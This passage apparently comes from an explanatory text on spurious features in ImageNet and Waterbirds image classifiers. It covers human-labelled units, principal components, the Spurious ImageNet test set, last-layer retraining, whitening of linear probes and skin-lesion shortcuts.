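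Five workers decided by majority vote whether each unit was "core", meaning it responded to the main object, or "spurious", meaning it responded to a separate object or the background. Of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, 160 were spurious, spread across 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The sample wasn't random, because Singla and Feizi had included the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy. But *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found a similar share of spurious pairs, 630 of 5,000.

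To test whether ordinary networks use these patterns, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of the class that most activated each unit and added noise where the heat map was bright. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes, which are male ducks. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The trends were similar when they matched the total strength of the noise, which they did because water can fill more of a picture than a head and so receive more noise.

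Drakes are an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core region. Across all classes, core and spurious regions mattered about equally to the four ordinary networks tested.

### Pictures with only the bird feeder

Noise in the background can lower accuracy even if the background alone would never produce the prediction. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for *harmful* spurious features, which trigger a class when the object is absent. They also argue that single units are a poor basis for the search. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, so the same unit may represent a core feature for one class and a spurious feature for another. They found that the top five units for "hummingbird" in Singla and Feizi's network responded to similar photographs,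 and none revealed the bird feeder that often appears with the bird.

Neuhaus and colleagues use combinations of units instead. For an image $x$ and a class $c$, let $\mathbf g(x)$ be the list of the units' contributions $w_{ck}F_k(x)$, and let $\bar{\mathbf g}$ be its average over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions $\mathbf v_1, \mathbf v_2, \dots$ in which these lists vary most from one image of the class to another. The logit is then

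$$S_c(x)=b_c+\sum_k \bar g_k+\sum_l \alpha_l(x),\qquad \alpha_l(x)=\Bigl(\sum_k v_{lk}\Bigr)\,\bigl\langle \mathbf g(x)-\bar{\mathbf g},\,\mathbf v_l\bigr\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose two units each contribute 3 to the hummingbird logit when there is a feeder, 1 when there isn't, and 2 on average. They vary together, so the component has the direction (0.71, 0.71). For a photograph with a feeder, $\alpha$ is 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, the amount the two units together raise the logit above the class average.

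The components describe variation within a class, so they would miss a pattern that appears equally in every photograph of the class. That pattern would end up in the constant term, though Singla and Feizi's ranking by average contribution could still find it. The feeder is well suited to component analysis because it was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

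For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generated a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variance, starting from plain grey and maximising $\alpha$. One researcher inspected the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second researcher checked the results.

| Study | Judged by people | Spurious | Classes affected |
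|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 class–unit pairs | 160 (13.8%) | 93 of 232 |
| *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | 5,000 class–unit pairs | 630 (12.6%) | 357 of 1,000 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 components | 322 (3.2%) | 233 of 1,000 |

The lower rate in the last row reflects a stricter standard and a longer list per class, so it doesn't mean the network had fewer faults.

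Neuhaus and colleagues then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures with the pattern but without the object. They examined the 625 highest-ranked photographs that their network assigned to the class. For "freight car", 179 of these showed no freight car, often just graffiti, yet three ordinary networks also classified them as freight cars. For "hummingbird", the number was 77, and many of those pictures showed red flowers. Even bees on a feeder were classified as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

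They used such searches to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. They kept only pictures that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so a network's error rate on this set would greatly overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The set is better suited to comparing networks. A network's score is roughly the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a real photograph of the class than for a picture with only the spurious feature.

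The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630, where 1 would be perfect. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. It scored 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. The final training used the same 1,000 classes in both cases, so the earlier training probably helped by producing units that separate feeders from birds more cleanly.

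Neuhaus and colleagues also tried a repair that does not change the weights. It subtracts a spurious component from the logit whenever the component is positive. The ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. ConvNeXt-L's score rose only from 0.803 to 0.819.

### New weights for the same units

If the fault lies in the weights, fitting new ones to better data should fix it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from the Places dataset. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56 of the 4,795 pictures.

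They first trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures in the ordinary way. Then they froze the units and replaced the last layer with one fitted to a smaller set containing equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. They repeated the fit ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but this average counts each group in proportion to its share of the training set, so a classifier can score higher by following the background.

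Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and give the accuracy for each group:

| Group | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The units were the same before and after, so every change in the table comes from the last layer. Training data can therefore affect a class through its weights alone, one of the two routes distinguished in the comparison of scenes and objects. The network had already learned to recognise the birds. In a separate test, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the unbalanced pictures correctly classified 93.7% of the worse-recognised type of bird, compared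 with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Waterbirds is a favourable case because the units came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes.

The new layer was also fitted to pictures the network hadn't trained on, with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) separated these influences by keeping the amount of data constant and varying only the balance. Retraining on new pictures with the old imbalance brought no real gain. Retraining the last layer at a given balance also gave worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained at that balance, and on Waterbirds the correlation between the two exceeded 0.9. So in this task, most of the effect of the balance on the worst group seems to pass through the last layer.

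The last layer accounts for much less of a network's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on Stylized-ImageNet for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those restyled pictures raises it to 81.4%, so replacing the last layer produced about a fifth of the change.

### Doing without background labels

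Balancing the groups requires someone to label the backgrounds. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing an advantage that the usual squared penalty gives to patterns that many units respond to. Suppose 20 identical units respond to water and one responds to webbed feet, all standardised. To move the logit by 1, the foot unit needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the penalty. The water units need only 0.05 each, and the squares of their weights add up to 0.05, so the penalty for the same effect is 20 times smaller. The classifier therefore relies on water even if feet are the better evidence.

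Whitening replaces the units with uncorrelated combinations that all have the same variance, so both routes need equally large weights. On Waterbirds, whitening gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than the original units and 23.6 points higher than standardised units. Standardising makes class weights easier to compare, but here it thus made the classifier more dependent on the background.

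The method helps only if the spurious pattern is the one with the large variance. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are the spurious feature. It may also make the weights harder to read. In the separable case that Holstege and colleagues analyse, the result amounts to multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix, the operation that gives suppressors their large weights.

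### Units that mix the object with the accident

No choice of weights can recover what the units don't represent. Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures of cars and trucks to handwritten digits, so that the digit was an easy spurious feature. A new last layer could still recognise the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without digits when the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a related condition under which ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

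Le and colleagues studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them and none of the cancers did. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some units with large new weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A class weight multiplies both responses by the same number, so refitting can't keep a unit's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch.

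On average, 96% of the new weights in this experiment were zero. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the method identified many irrelevant units. But they used Kirichenko and colleagues' settings, which include a penalty designed to produce zeros. Some of the discarded units may also have duplicated others.

To separate a lesion from a patch within one unit, one would have to split the unit's response into several features, as sparse autoencoders try to do. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply a related technique to vision transformers. They look for shortcuts without human labels by comparing the strength of the connection between two features to how often both are active together, and then intervene on the features responsible for a particular prediction. They report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods on Waterbirds.
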